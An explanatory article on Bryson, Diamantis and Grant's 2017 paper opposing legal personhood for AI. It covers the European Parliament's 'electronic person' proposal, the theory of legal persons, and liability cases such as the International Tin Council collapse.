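# "Of, for, and by the people": Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's case against legal personhood for AI

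## What is the paper, and which proposal did it answer?

*Of, For, and By the People* (2017) is a paper in which the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against making robots or AI systems legal persons. They accept that a legislature could do this, but they say that no moral duty requires it and that people would use such legal persons to escape responsibility for harm.

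"Of, for, and by the people" appeared online in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* on 8 September 2017. About seven months earlier, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant wrote the paper in response. They use "robot", "AI" and "synthetic person" interchangeably. "Synthetic person" is their term for a wholly artificial entity that the law has made a person.

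### Natural and juridical persons

A legal person is any entity to which a legal system gives rights, duties or both. Legal personality, or legal personhood, is the status of being one. Human beings are natural persons. Juridical persons are non-human legal persons, such as companies.

Suppose three friends set up a company to run a bakery. The company, not the friends, owns the ovens, rents the shop and employs the baker. If a customer breaks a tooth on a stone in the bread, she sues the company, which pays from its own account. People have to sign documents and argue in court on its behalf, but the property and debts belong to the company and stay with it when one of the friends sells her share.

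Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its debts. If each friend put in €10,000 and the bakery collapses owing €100,000, each loses that €10,000, but the creditors cannot take their houses. The rule makes it safer to invest in a business, but it also tempts people to take the money out of a company and leave the debts in it. To counter this, courts in many countries have a remedy called veil piercing, in which a judge disregards the juridical person and holds the people behind it liable.

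An electronic person would be a new kind of juridical person with its own money. Most of the dispute is about who pays when it has none left.

### The Parliament's request of February 2017

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the file, presented a draft in May 2016, and the full Parliament adopted a revised text on 16 February 2017. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

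Members of the European Parliament were worried about compensation for people harmed by robots. Their *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) described existing law as adequate where a victim could trace a robot's act to a particular manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products also let victims claim without showing fault, but they had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Both routes might fail if a robot kept learning after its sale. For example, a delivery robot might learn over months of trips to cut across a car park, and one day knock somebody down. If the robot had no defect when it left the factory and nobody foresaw the habit, members feared that the traditional rules would not identify anyone who had to pay.

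Paragraph 59 lists six options for the Commission to study. Five concern money and records: compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund for uninsured harm, limited liability for makers and owners who contribute to such a fund or jointly insure, how to organise and finance the funds, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth, paragraph 59(f), made the resolution famous. In it, members raise the idea of giving robots their own legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most advanced autonomous robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members add that this personality might also apply whenever a robot makes its own decisions or deals with third parties without human direction.

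None of this was law, because the Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. The request on electronic persons was weaker still, since members asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" the six options when it assessed the effects of a future law. They also said in paragraph 56 that, for the present at least, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

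The European Parliament's earlier *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) went further. In it, Delvaux proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to pay for damage. She also wanted the compensation fund to take in investments, donations and payments for the robots' services, which would have given an electronic person something like an income. And she wrote that the greater a robot's autonomy, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". The adopted text leaves out the rights and the income, and it reverses the draft's position on responsibility by giving whoever trained a robot more responsibility the more the robot can learn and the longer its training.

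Bryson, Diamantis and Grant mix the draft and adopted versions of the proposal. They quote paragraph 59(f) as the Parliament adopted it. But when they argue that members had not ruled out legal personality for robots, they rely on a description of whether robots should possess a legal status as a "fundamental question". That phrase comes from the 2016 draft. The committee had already replaced it with a milder passage, on whether ordinary liability rules were sufficient, in its motion of 27 January, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Their point still holds, because paragraph 59(f) alone leaves the possibility open. But their fear of robots that hold rights against people, with no enforceable duties in return, fits the draft better than the text that members voted for.

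The Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which excludes a program that runs only on a server. Bryson and her co-authors set no such requirement, so their argument also applies to software agents that the resolution did not cover.

### The authors, the title and the starting point

Bryson, then at the University of Bath, had argued since 2009 that engineers can choose not to build machines to which people would owe moral duties. Diamantis, of the University of Iowa, works on corporate crime, where scholars have long had to ask how the law can punish something without a body. Grant is an international lawyer from Cambridge. The paper draws on all three backgrounds, though its most detailed cases come from international law, where states have created some very unusual juridical persons. The three authors list themselves alphabetically and state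 that they contributed equally. The paper grew partly out of a June 2017 workshop on AI personhood at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

The title comes from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address of November 1863, in which he hoped that "government of the people, by the people, for the people" would survive. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant apply the phrase to law. In their view, a legal system exists to protect the interests of the people it already recognises, so unless a change is morally necessary, lawmakers should judge any new kind of legal person by its costs and benefits to those people. The subtitle is "the legal lacuna of synthetic persons". A lacuna is a gap in the law, usually one that lawmakers failed to foresee. Lawmakers would create this one themselves by recognising synthetic persons, and anyone able to build a robot could then make another entity through which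 a human being could escape responsibility.

For their starting point the authors go to the legal scholar S. M. Solaiman, who had compared robots with corporations, idols and chimpanzees in the same journal earlier in 2017. As they summarise Solaiman, a legal person must meet two conditions:

1. It can know its rights and exercise them as a legal agent.
2. It is subject to the legal sanctions that ordinarily apply to humans.

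Bryson, Diamantis and Grant rely mainly on the second condition, and doubt that anyone could or should design a machine to satisfy it. The conditions are too strict to describe existing law, since a newborn baby is a natural person everywhere even though it knows none of its rights and no court would punish it. They work better as a test for a new kind of legal person whose whole purpose is to owe damages, which is roughly how the paper uses them.

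### What became of the proposal

The loudest opposition came in spring 2018, when Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of France's national research centre, wrote an open letter to the Commission. Her call for signatures, reproduced in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), explains that she was acting then because the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics, and she thought it might include legal personality. Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a blog post by a signatory at Utrecht University.

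According to Euronews (2018), the signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They first attacked its premise that victims would be unable to prove who was liable. The signatories thought Members of Parliament believed this because science fiction and sensational press announcements had led them to overrate what robots could do.

The rest of the letter, which UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* printed in full, goes through the legal models that a robot's status might follow. If robots were treated as natural persons, they would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of humans. The company model presupposes people who represent and direct the company, and a robot has none. A trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, is complicated and still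 ultimately needs a human trustee.

The human-rights argument is the weakest of these. It works only if legal personality must include every right and duty, but the law can grant some without others, as it does for companies. Paragraph 59(f) named one duty and no rights. The sociologist James Hughes, who expects that some future robots will deserve rights, told Gizmodo that the reasoning was circular. The point about companies is better, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also make a version of it. But it fits poorly with the letter's opening claim, because if people can be found to answer for what a robot does, it is not so clear that nobody stands behind the robot.

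Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had no part in the letter, told Gizmodo that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers", an objection closer to the paper's own. She added that cats also make autonomous decisions but aren't held legally responsible for them.

At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, described in a RENFORCE post, Sybe de Vries also questioned whether the EU had the power to grant robots legal personality. The EU can harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market, but an entirely new regime of civil law would be hard to justify on that basis. The post's author also found the Parliament's definition of autonomy hard to apply, because it requires decisions to be free of "external control or influence" and every robot is built by someone.

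The Commission had meanwhile appointed an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the group concluded that, for purposes of liability, "it is not necessary to give autonomous systems a legal personality". It reasoned that even when technology is fully autonomous, the harm it causes can generally be attributed to risks for which an existing person or company is responsible. Where it cannot, the group thought new rules aimed at individuals would be better than a new category of person.

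They also considered an electronic person with only duties, which is close to what paragraph 59(f) literally describes. A legislature could in theory create one, but it would be of no practical use, because civil liability means paying money and an electronic person without assets would have none. Somebody would have to fund it, and the fund would cap what victims could recover.

The experts illustrate this with a driverless car that is itself liable for its accidents. If the car's assets are too small, victims will go after whoever benefits from running it, and courts will end up "piercing the electronic veil". If the assets are enough to pay what victims would get under the existing rules, personality is "a mere formality". This second claim is slightly hasty, because a well-funded car would at least spare victims the search for a defendant, which was the Parliament's original concern.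 But the experts had another way to spare them that search. They recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for the operator of technology that can typically cause significant harm in public places. The operator is the person who controls the risk and benefits from the activity. The experts also recommended compulsory insurance for some of these risks, and they took no position on whether an AI might one day have a role in company law, for instance as a board member.

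The Parliament itself then dropped the idea. On 20 October 2020 it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its own summary. In paragraph 7, members write that harm from AI systems is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems", and that it is not necessary to give these systems legal personality. They also concede there that it may be impossible in practice to trace a harmful act back to a specific human input or design decision. That difficulty had led them towards electronic persons in 2017, but they now proposed to get round it by holding liable the various people who create, maintain or control the risk.

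None of these documents credits Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies cites the open letter, but not the paper, in its pages on legal personality. The European Parliament lists the experts' report, but not the paper, among the texts it took into account in 2020. Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework* notes that a companion resolution on intellectual property, of the same day, also opposed legal personality for AI. Some legal scholars thought the Parliament was wrong, including Papakonstantinou and de Hert, who argued against its position in a blog post of 25 November 2020, *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*.

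## What does the paper say a legal person is, and when should the law create one?

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant define a legal person as a holder of rights and duties, relying on a 1928 article by the legal scholar Bryant Smith. They add that a legal system invents this status for its own ends, that it can give different persons different rights and duties, and that what it grants on paper may have no effect in practice. They support each point with real cases but get some of the details wrong.

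### A status that the law invents

Lawmakers and judges, rather than an entity's nature, determine whether it is a legal person. At various times they have refused the status to human beings and given it to things nothing like human beings. US federal law defines "person" to include corporations, and in 1945 the US Supreme Court called corporate personality "a fiction intended to be acted upon as though it were a fact".

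Germany, Belgium, Great Britain, Italy, Japan and Switzerland set up the Bank for International Settlements by treaty in 1930. It was a company with shares but also a person under international law, which until then had mostly dealt with states. Some of those involved doubted that this was legally possible, so the founders also gave the Bank a status in Swiss law, while providing that Swiss law would not govern it for its most important purposes. When a dispute about the Bank reached arbitration, one side argued that it could not be an international person because part of its work was commercial. The arbitrators rejected this in 2002, reasoning that the Bank was an international person because states had accepted it as one, whatever work it did. By the same reasoning, a parliament could make a robot a legal person without establishing that it thinks or feels.

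Bryson, Diamantis and Grant explain legal personhood through fictionalism, the philosophical view that in some areas of life people talk as if false statements were true because doing so is useful. For example, people discuss how many dragons Daenerys Targaryen has in *Game of Thrones* even though she does not exist. Similarly, lawyers talk about companies as people, so a company can sign a contract and owe money under it.

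The legal philosopher John Danaher admired the paper but disliked its description of legal personality as a pretence. In *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he argues that legal personality is a social construction, like money or marriage. People invented marriage, but a woman who says she is married is not pretending, and calling such a status a pretence makes it sound trivial. Danaher is right by the paper's own definition. If a legal person is whatever has legal rights and duties, then a company is one. That would be false only if "person" meant a being with a mind, which is the confusion the authors want to avoid. Their argument requires only that lawmakers create the status and choose its terms, not that the status is a pretence.

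Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) point out in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that *persona ficta*, the Latin term behind "fictional person", comes from a verb meaning to make. The term did not originally suggest make-believe either. They also argue that when a legislature is said to make a river a legal person, the person is actually an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. Parliament could abolish the organisation and the river would still be there. An electronic person would likewise be separate from the robot. If somebody scrapped the robot, the legal person could remain, and lawmakers would have to decide what happened to the legal person's money.

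### A bundle that can be divided

In 1948 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state. The judges answered in 1949 (the paper says 1948) that it could, because it was an international person. They added that this did not make the UN a state or give it the same rights and duties as one. A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while the UN has those that its purposes and functions require.

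Legal persons within a single country can also have different rights and duties. American corporations have most constitutional rights, but they cannot refuse to incriminate themselves in a criminal trial. Children and non-citizens have different rights and duties from adult citizens, sometimes for good reasons. Legal systems have also denied rights to women and minorities for bad reasons.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant conclude that nobody should ask whether robots ought to have "legal personality" as such. A legislature that grants it without listing the rights and duties involved leaves judges to work them out later. Their example of a legal person whose rights and duties differ from a human being's is New Zealand's Whanganui River, where the main concern was that nobody should own the river. New Zealand's legislation is less precise than this suggests. The Te Urewera national park, which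 the paper also mentions, became a legal entity in 2014 with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person" (quoted in Chesterman 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*). That wording does little to specify which rights and duties the park has, although New Zealand did appoint trustees to act for the river and the park.

India offered a far better illustration of the danger, but Bryson, Diamantis and Grant missed it. Their paper lists the Ganges and the Yamuna among the natural features that "now have" legal personhood. The High Court of the state of Uttarakhand granted it on 20 March 2017, in a case about two state governments' failure to set up a management board for the Ganges. The judges relied on earlier rulings that a Hindu idol can be a legal person, according to a case record from UNEP, the UN's environment programme. They gave the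 rivers all the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person, as the legal publisher SCC Online reports, and appointed three officials to act in place of parents.

The state government appealed against the order, which had given the two rivers every duty of a human being. Its lawyers said it was unclear who would have to pay damages when the rivers flooded, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench, and they pointed out that both rivers also run through other states. India's Supreme Court suspended the order on 7 July (*Rivers do not have same rights as humans*, 2017), two months before the paper came out. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant last consulted their source, a *Guardian* article from March, six weeks after the suspension. They missed the news, and so left out the government's question about who would pay the rivers' debts.

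Visa Kurki, a legal theorist at the University of Helsinki, thinks the usual definition is too loose. In *Legal Personhood* (2023) he calls it the "Orthodox View", which is that anything with a legal right or duty is a legal person. But slaves in the American South could stand trial for crimes and appeal their convictions, and modern laws protect animals from cruelty. The Orthodox View would therefore count both those slaves and today's cattle as legal persons, though lawyers class them as non-persons.

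Under Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, an entity is a legal person only if it has a substantial cluster of rights and duties. Kurki divides these into passive and active legal personhood. Passive legal personhood consists of protections that a being can enjoy without doing anything, as a baby does. Active legal personhood is the ability to act in law by making contracts, managing property and answering for one's actions.

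Kurki had already applied the theory to AI in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019). Suppose people come to believe household robots feel pain, and parliament passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. Kurki says that if the robots matter for their own sake, they now have a legal right, but they are no more legal persons than animals are. They would probably be legal persons if nobody could own them any longer and switching one off counted as attempted homicide. A machine that does not matter for its own sake could still be an active legal person if it were good enough at owning things, making contracts and adjusting its behaviour to legal penalties. A river can do none of this and, in Kurki's view, does not matter for its own sake, so it is not a legal person even if a legislature declares it one.

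Here Kurki contradicts the paper, which puts no such limit on lawmakers. The disagreement matters more for rivers than for robots, because a sufficiently capable machine could qualify on either view. Kurki's observation that some parts of the bundle of rights and duties depend on others is more useful for the robot debate. For example, a duty to pay damages requires a right to own property, which is why the EU's expert group saw no practical use in an electronic person with duties alone.

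The loose definition also lets people mean different things by legal personhood. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor distinguish a "singularist" view, on which one right or duty is enough to make something a legal person, from a "cluster" view like Kurki's. A singularist who asks whether robots should be legal persons may only have in mind a rule against mistreating them. On the cluster view, the question is whether robots should be able to do much of what people or companies can do in law.

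Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say the question should be settled one right at a time, but they do not settle it that way. They acknowledge that a full treatment would go through the rights and duties in turn, but say their main aim is to urge caution. As Danaher noticed, their objection therefore stays general. This is a gap in their argument, because some parts of legal personhood are much more dangerous than others. A bank account in a robot's name, from which victims could claim compensation, would do little harm by itself, but a rule that the robot's owner owes nothing beyond what is in the account could do a lot of harm.

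### Rights that exist only on paper

A legal right is of little use to an entity that cannot get into court. Being a legal person does not automatically give an entity standing, which is the right to bring a particular claim before a particular court or body. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to respect for its existence and allows anyone to go to court on its behalf. As evidence that this works, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant cite a 2011 case in which, they write, "private Ecuadorians" successfully sued the provincial government of Loja over a road that was damaging a watershed.

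The plaintiffs were in fact two foreigners. Suárez (2013), in *Defending nature*, identifies them as Richard Frederick Wheeler and Eleanor Geer Huddle, who had arrived in Ecuador in 2007 and bought land beside the Vilcabamba River. Natalia Greene's article on the ruling, apparently the one the paper cites, also names them. The province was widening the road without an environmental licence, and its contractor dumped rock and soil on the riverbank. Floods followed, damaging properties that included Wheeler and Huddle's land. An expert assessment for a local court cleared the roadworks of blame in 2009, but environment ministry inspectors blamed them the next year. In December 2010 a judge rejected the suit, ruling that the defendants had not received proper notice. Wheeler and Huddle appealed, and on 30 March 2011 the provincial court found that the province had violated the river's rights.

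The mistake about nationality doesn't weaken the argument. If anything, the two foreigners' victory shows how broad Ecuador's rule is. But their own land had flooded, and they sued even though their lawyer warned them that they would probably get no compensation. A river without such neighbours could have the same rights but nobody to enforce them.

Chesterman is more sceptical about what such cases can teach. He suggests that nature's legal personality may be little more than a way around the rules on standing, letting people sue over damage to a forest without showing that they were harmed themselves. Ecuador gave nature rights but no obligations, whereas those who want legal personality for AI mostly want somebody to blame when things go wrong, which requires AI to have obligations.

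Obligations also need a procedure for enforcing them, as the history of the UN shows. The 1949 opinion established that the UN could bring claims against others, but its duty to answer claims was in doubt until 1999, when the International Court of Justice confirmed that it could be responsible for harm it caused. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say that there is still no reliable way to sue an international organisation, and they expect similar trouble with robots. The first time an electronic person came to court, lawyers would dispute whether it could sue, whether anyone could sue it, and how rules written for other persons applied to it.

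### Three purposes of a legal system

If lawmakers can create legal persons at will, they need some way to decide when they should. The authors propose to ask whether a new legal person would serve the basic purposes of a human legal system, which they take to be these:

1. It furthers the material interests of the legal persons it recognises.
2. It enforces moral rights and obligations that are weighty enough, by making them legal ones.
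3. Where equally weighty moral rights of two types of entity conflict, it prefers those of human beings.

The first purpose covers everyone who is already a legal person, including companies, so a robot's material interests would start to count once the law recognised it as a legal person. This makes it important whom the law admits. Danaher remarks that the dispute is about who "the people" are.

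Bryson, Diamantis and Grant admit that the third purpose is speciesism, meaning a preference for one's own species, but they describe the preference as slight. As written, it only breaks ties. If a human's minor moral right conflicted with another being's much weightier right, the weightier right would prevail.

A robot could pass this test if it had moral rights of its own, or if making it a person benefited the people and companies that the law already protects. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubt that legal personhood for robots would have that benefit.

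### Does morality require it?

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant note that there is no agreement on what makes something a moral patient. Consciousness is the usual criterion, but scholars use the word for several different things, and some define it so that anything conscious deserves moral concern, which makes the test circular. The authors say there is no wide agreement that current robots meet any criterion, but they expect public feeling to shift as machines get better at imitating people.

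They then turn to Bryson's earlier argument that nobody has to build a machine with moral claims. AI need not come to resemble a human adult, so people can ask whether anyone should try to make it do so. Governments could ban the attempt, as they might ban human cloning, or restrict it to small-scale, individual work and keep the results off the market.

These two parts of the argument are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows what gives a being moral rights, engineers cannot be sure which designs to avoid, and they might build a moral patient without meaning to. The uncertainty also gives little reason to be confident that a given machine has no moral rights. It remained in January 2026, when Chesterman (2026) wrote in *From Slaves to Synths?* that no AI system yet displays evidence of consciousness, but that people do not understand consciousness even in themselves.

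In his 2020 article, Chesterman cites the paper as an example of writers who admit that speciesism may ultimately be the only basis for denying personality to AI. He replies that if machines ever become so sophisticated that this is the best defence people have, "the problem may not be their legal status but our own". This is unfair to the paper's argument about present machines, which is mainly about accountability and depends very little on a preference for humans. The reply would be stronger if someone built a machine that sophisticated, which Bryson would rather nobody did.

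If someone does build a machine that can suffer, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say lawmakers should still first check whether its legal rights would conflict with those of existing persons. But the machine's moral rights would not depend on whether its makers should have built it, just as a child's rights do not depend on whether its parents were wise to have it. Under the law's second purpose, lawmakers should enforce any moral rights that are weighty enough, whoever holds them. The preference for humans would not justify an owner in tormenting the machine just because it was convenient. The paper's test would therefore give the machine some legal protection, which could already make it a legal person under the definition the paper borrows from Smith.

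Kurki's account gives Bryson, Diamantis and Grant a possible reply, because a Robot Welfare Act could protect the machine without making it a person. That may be enough for a machine with the moral standing of a dog, but it would seem much less adequate for one with the moral standing of a human being. Alexander and colleagues argue that the law creates companies but merely recognises human beings, whose basic rights come from what they already are. If a machine were like human beings in this respect, lawmakers would have to decide its legal status by what it deserved rather than by what suited everyone else. Alexander and colleagues would leave today's AI systems as objects, but they tentatively favour recognising some far more human-like future systems, mainly because they think the law would otherwise become incoherent.

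The paper ends by urging that synthetic entities "never become persons, either in law or fact". Its test supports the legal part of this only if no one ever builds a synthetic entity that is a person in fact.

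## How would an electronic person let people escape accountability?

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant describe two ways an electronic person could leave a victim with nobody to compensate them. People might use the robot as a liability shield, a legal person that protects those who caused or profited from a harm from having to pay for it. Or the robot might harm somebody when no human is directing it.

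### The robot as a liability shield

Suppose a company wants to do something profitable that is likely to injure people. Today it would have to expect claims for damages. If robots could be legal persons, the company could give the work to a robot, leave a little money in the robot's account and keep the profits. An accident victim would then have a claim against the robot, which could pay only what was in the account. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant are sure that people would design robots specifically for activities with a high legal risk.

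People already use companies in this way, and the usual remedy is veil piercing. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubt that it would help much against robots. Judges need a legal basis to pierce the veil, and they seldom do it even when they have one. The paper quotes two American scholars of company law, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who wrote in 1985 that veil piercing happens "freakishly", like lightning. Judges have reason to be sparing, since investors could not rely on limited liability if courts often set it aside. The authors use the International Tin Council to show what happens when judges find no legal basis.

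### The collapse of the International Tin Council

Tin-producing and tin-buying countries created the Council by a treaty signed in 1954 to keep the price of tin steady. Its manager ran a buffer stock of tin and cash, buying tin when the price fell below an agreed floor and selling when it rose above a ceiling. Under the treaty in force in the 1980s, governments paid for the first 30,000 tonnes and the Council could borrow to buy another 20,000. By then its members were 23 states, including Britain, and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. The treaty had rules for sharing out whatever was left in the buffer stock at the end, but none for debts greater than the stock was worth.

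When the price fell below the floor, the manager kept buying, partly with borrowed money. On 24 October 1985 the Council announced that it could not meet its obligations. In *Conduct Unbecoming*, Mallory puts its liabilities to banks and metal brokers at £900 million. Britain offered to pay its share and urged the other members to do the same, but talks with the creditors had broken down by March 1986, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament.

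The creditors then sued the member states. One broker, J. H. Rayner, had already won an arbitration award of about £16 million against the Council but received nothing. On 26 October 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected the claims in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia*.

To get money from the states, the creditors had argued that the Council was merely a name under which the states traded, that the states were liable for its debts under English or international law, and that it had signed contracts as their agent. The judges replied that a British order of 1972 had given the Council the legal capacities of a company, so it was a separate legal person and it alone had made the contracts. Even if the states had a duty under international law to cover its debts, British courts could not enforce that duty, because Parliament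 had never made it part of British law.

Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but regretted it, saying the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He thought the governments ought to pay and that diplomats would have to arrange it. Less than three months later, the British trade secretary announced a settlement of £182.5 million, of which Britain would contribute up to £31.79 million (Hansard, 1990). The 36 creditors accepted just over a third of their original demand, according to The Northern Miner's *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance*.

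Bryson, Diamantis and Grant get several parts of this story wrong. They write that the states were trying to "corner the world market for tin" and that the Council ran up debts when success looked likely. But the consuming countries had as many votes as the producers and no interest in cornering the market, and the Council went bankrupt propping up a falling price. They also say that nobody could sue the Council in an English court. It was immune from most lawsuits, but not from the enforcement of arbitration awards, which several brokers had. They mention that the governments might have chosen to pay, but not that a settlement followed.

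Their explanation of why the creditors lost is also doubtful. They say the judges lacked useful precedents because the Council was so novel. But the creditors lost because the judges treated the Council, a very odd legal person, like an ordinary company. Lord Templeman thought the case was simple. He relied on *Salomon v Salomon*, the 1897 decision that established the separation between an English company and its owners, and said that traders who deal with a corporation without guarantees or security do so "at their peril".

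This makes the Tin Council a better warning about robots than Bryson, Diamantis and Grant realised. A judge could turn a victim away just by applying the normal rules of company law, even if nothing about electronic persons was confusing. The banks and brokers could have asked the governments for guarantees before doing business with the Council, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would have had no chance to negotiate beforehand.

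Templeman also pointed out that Parliament could have made the member states liable for the Council's debts, but had not. A legislature that created electronic persons could make owners and manufacturers liable in the same way. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say that lawmakers must settle this in advance, and the case supports them on this point.

### The Cayuga arbitration

The paper contrasts the Tin Council with an arbitration between Britain and the United States over payments to the Cayuga, one of the Iroquois nations. In 1795 the state of New York promised the nation $1,800 a year forever. The nation split around the War of 1812, and New York then paid only the Cayugas in the United States. Britain claimed a share for those in Canada.

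In 1926, the arbitrators decided that the "Cayuga Nation" was a legal unit only under New York law. On a strict view, New York could therefore decide who belonged to it. The arbitrators thought this unjust, so they looked behind the legal person to the people it was supposed to benefit, and awarded $100,000 for the Canadian Cayugas.

The arbitrators did so to give the members money, whereas a robot's victim would want a court to take money from the people behind the legal person, which is a much bigger step. The arbitrators also had unusual freedom, because their governing treaty required them to apply equity, or general fairness, alongside international law. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant acknowledge this but omit the arbitrators' other ground. In the award, reprinted in the United Nations' collection of arbitral decisions, the arbitrators say that they need not rely on fairness alone. In the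 1814 Treaty of Ghent, the United States had promised to restore the rights that Indian nations had enjoyed in 1811, and the arbitrators held that this promise covered the Canadian Cayugas' share.

### A robot with nobody behind it

A court can at least try to hold the people behind a company responsible for what it does, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant worry about a robot that nobody directs once it is running. If that robot were a legal person, a court that tried to pierce the veil might find no one to hold responsible.

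Suing the robot itself would also be difficult. Managers represent a company in court because they have an interest in what happens to it. A robot without such people would have to argue its own case or hire a lawyer, which would take money. The law could require its makers to put money in an account for it, but the robot might spend it all and then be unable to pay anyone. When a human being cannot pay, there are other responses, from an apology to prison. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think these would be impossible, unsatisfying or ineffective for a robot. Chesterman similarly argues that a fine deters a company because it influences the managers, but would change an AI system's behaviour only if its programmers had made it pursue financial gain.

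Bryson, Diamantis and Grant note that the US Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual*, by contrast, places the duties of the law of war on the people who use an autonomous weapon, not on the weapon.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant compare the likely results with two international organisations. A robot that had run out of money would be "accountable but empty", like the Tin Council. Its victims could win their case and still collect nothing. A robot with plenty of money that nobody had a reliable way to sue would be "fully-financed but unaccountable", like the UN. Their description of the Tin Council is right, but it contradicts their earlier statement that nobody could sue the Council.

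A robot that nobody directs is a smaller problem if the law treats it as a product, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without controlling the product after the sale. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the victim may get nothing, but that can already happen with any product. The new danger arises if lawmakers make the robot liable instead of its manufacturer.

### An illustration with a delivery robot

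Suppose a delivery robot with €50,000 in its account injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to €1,000,000. For the table, suppose also that the operator and manufacturer can pay whatever they owe, and that a robot with legal personality is liable in their place.

| Status of the robot | Who owes the damages | What the victim can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The operator or manufacturer, if she proves her case | €1,000,000, or nothing if she cannot prove it |
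| Legal person | The robot | €50,000 |
| Legal person with compulsory insurance of €1,000,000 | The robot, with its insurer paying | €1,000,000 |

If the robot is an uninsured legal person, the victim is left €950,000 short. She might still prefer this if her case against the operator and manufacturer were nearly hopeless. Ignoring legal costs, a certain €50,000 is worth more on average than a chance of €1,000,000 only if that chance is below 5%. Electronic persons would fail victims most badly after the worst accidents. If she had instead lost €40,000, the robot could pay all of it, and she would not have to work out which company was to blame.

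Compulsory insurance solves the victim's problem, but lawmakers could require the operator to buy the same policy while the robot remains property. The amount of cover matters more than the robot's legal status. If the policy were limited to €500,000, the victim would collect €550,000, including the €50,000 in the account.

The comparison would also change if the robot were liable in addition to its operator and manufacturer. The victim could then collect €50,000 from the robot and pursue the companies for the rest, so she would be no worse off than before. Paragraph 59(f) of the Parliament's resolution left open whether the robot's liability would add to that of people and companies or replace it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant assume it would replace it, and much of their argument depends on that assumption.

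### Would victims be worse off than they are now?

Danaher's main objection, in his 2017 post on Philosophical Disquisitions, is that autonomous machines make it hard to hold people responsible whether or not the machines are legal persons. A manufacturer's lawyers can already argue that nobody could have foreseen an injury. People raise the same worry about autonomous weapons and driverless cars, which are property. To make a case against legal personality, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant need to show that it would make the problem worse, and Danaher thinks they do little more than assert this.

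Danaher adds that legislators would have to pass a law to create electronic persons and address liability while drafting it. If they did nothing, lawyers could continue to exploit vague old rules, so victims might be better off with electronic persons. He was not recommending them, and suspected other reforms would work better.

He is right that the paper lacks a proper comparison. But the Tin Council gives reason to doubt that drafting a law would control the problem. In 1944, when Parliament debated a bill on the legal powers of international organisations, some members feared that one might break a contract and leave a British contractor without redress. The minister called this "inconceivable", because the organisations would accept arbitration and obey the result. Lord Griffiths quoted that assurance 45 years later, in a case brought partly by brokers who had won in arbitration and received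 nothing.

Chesterman partly supplies the missing comparison. He argues that existing law places responsibility on people and companies. Legal personality for AI would shift some of it away from them and give them an incentive to transfer more risk to electronic persons. Limited liability also shifts risk, but it at least encourages investment. Chesterman also thinks that people often overstate the gaps in existing law. If he is right, electronic persons would expose victims to a large new risk to solve a fairly small problem. His argument has the same limit as the paper's, since the risk shifts only if the robot's liability replaces someone else's.

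The EU's product liability law, the alternative to electronic persons, has changed since Danaher wrote about it. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI and makes it easier for claimants to prove their case, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *EU Product Liability Directive*. In some circumstances a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, which worried the Parliament in 2017.

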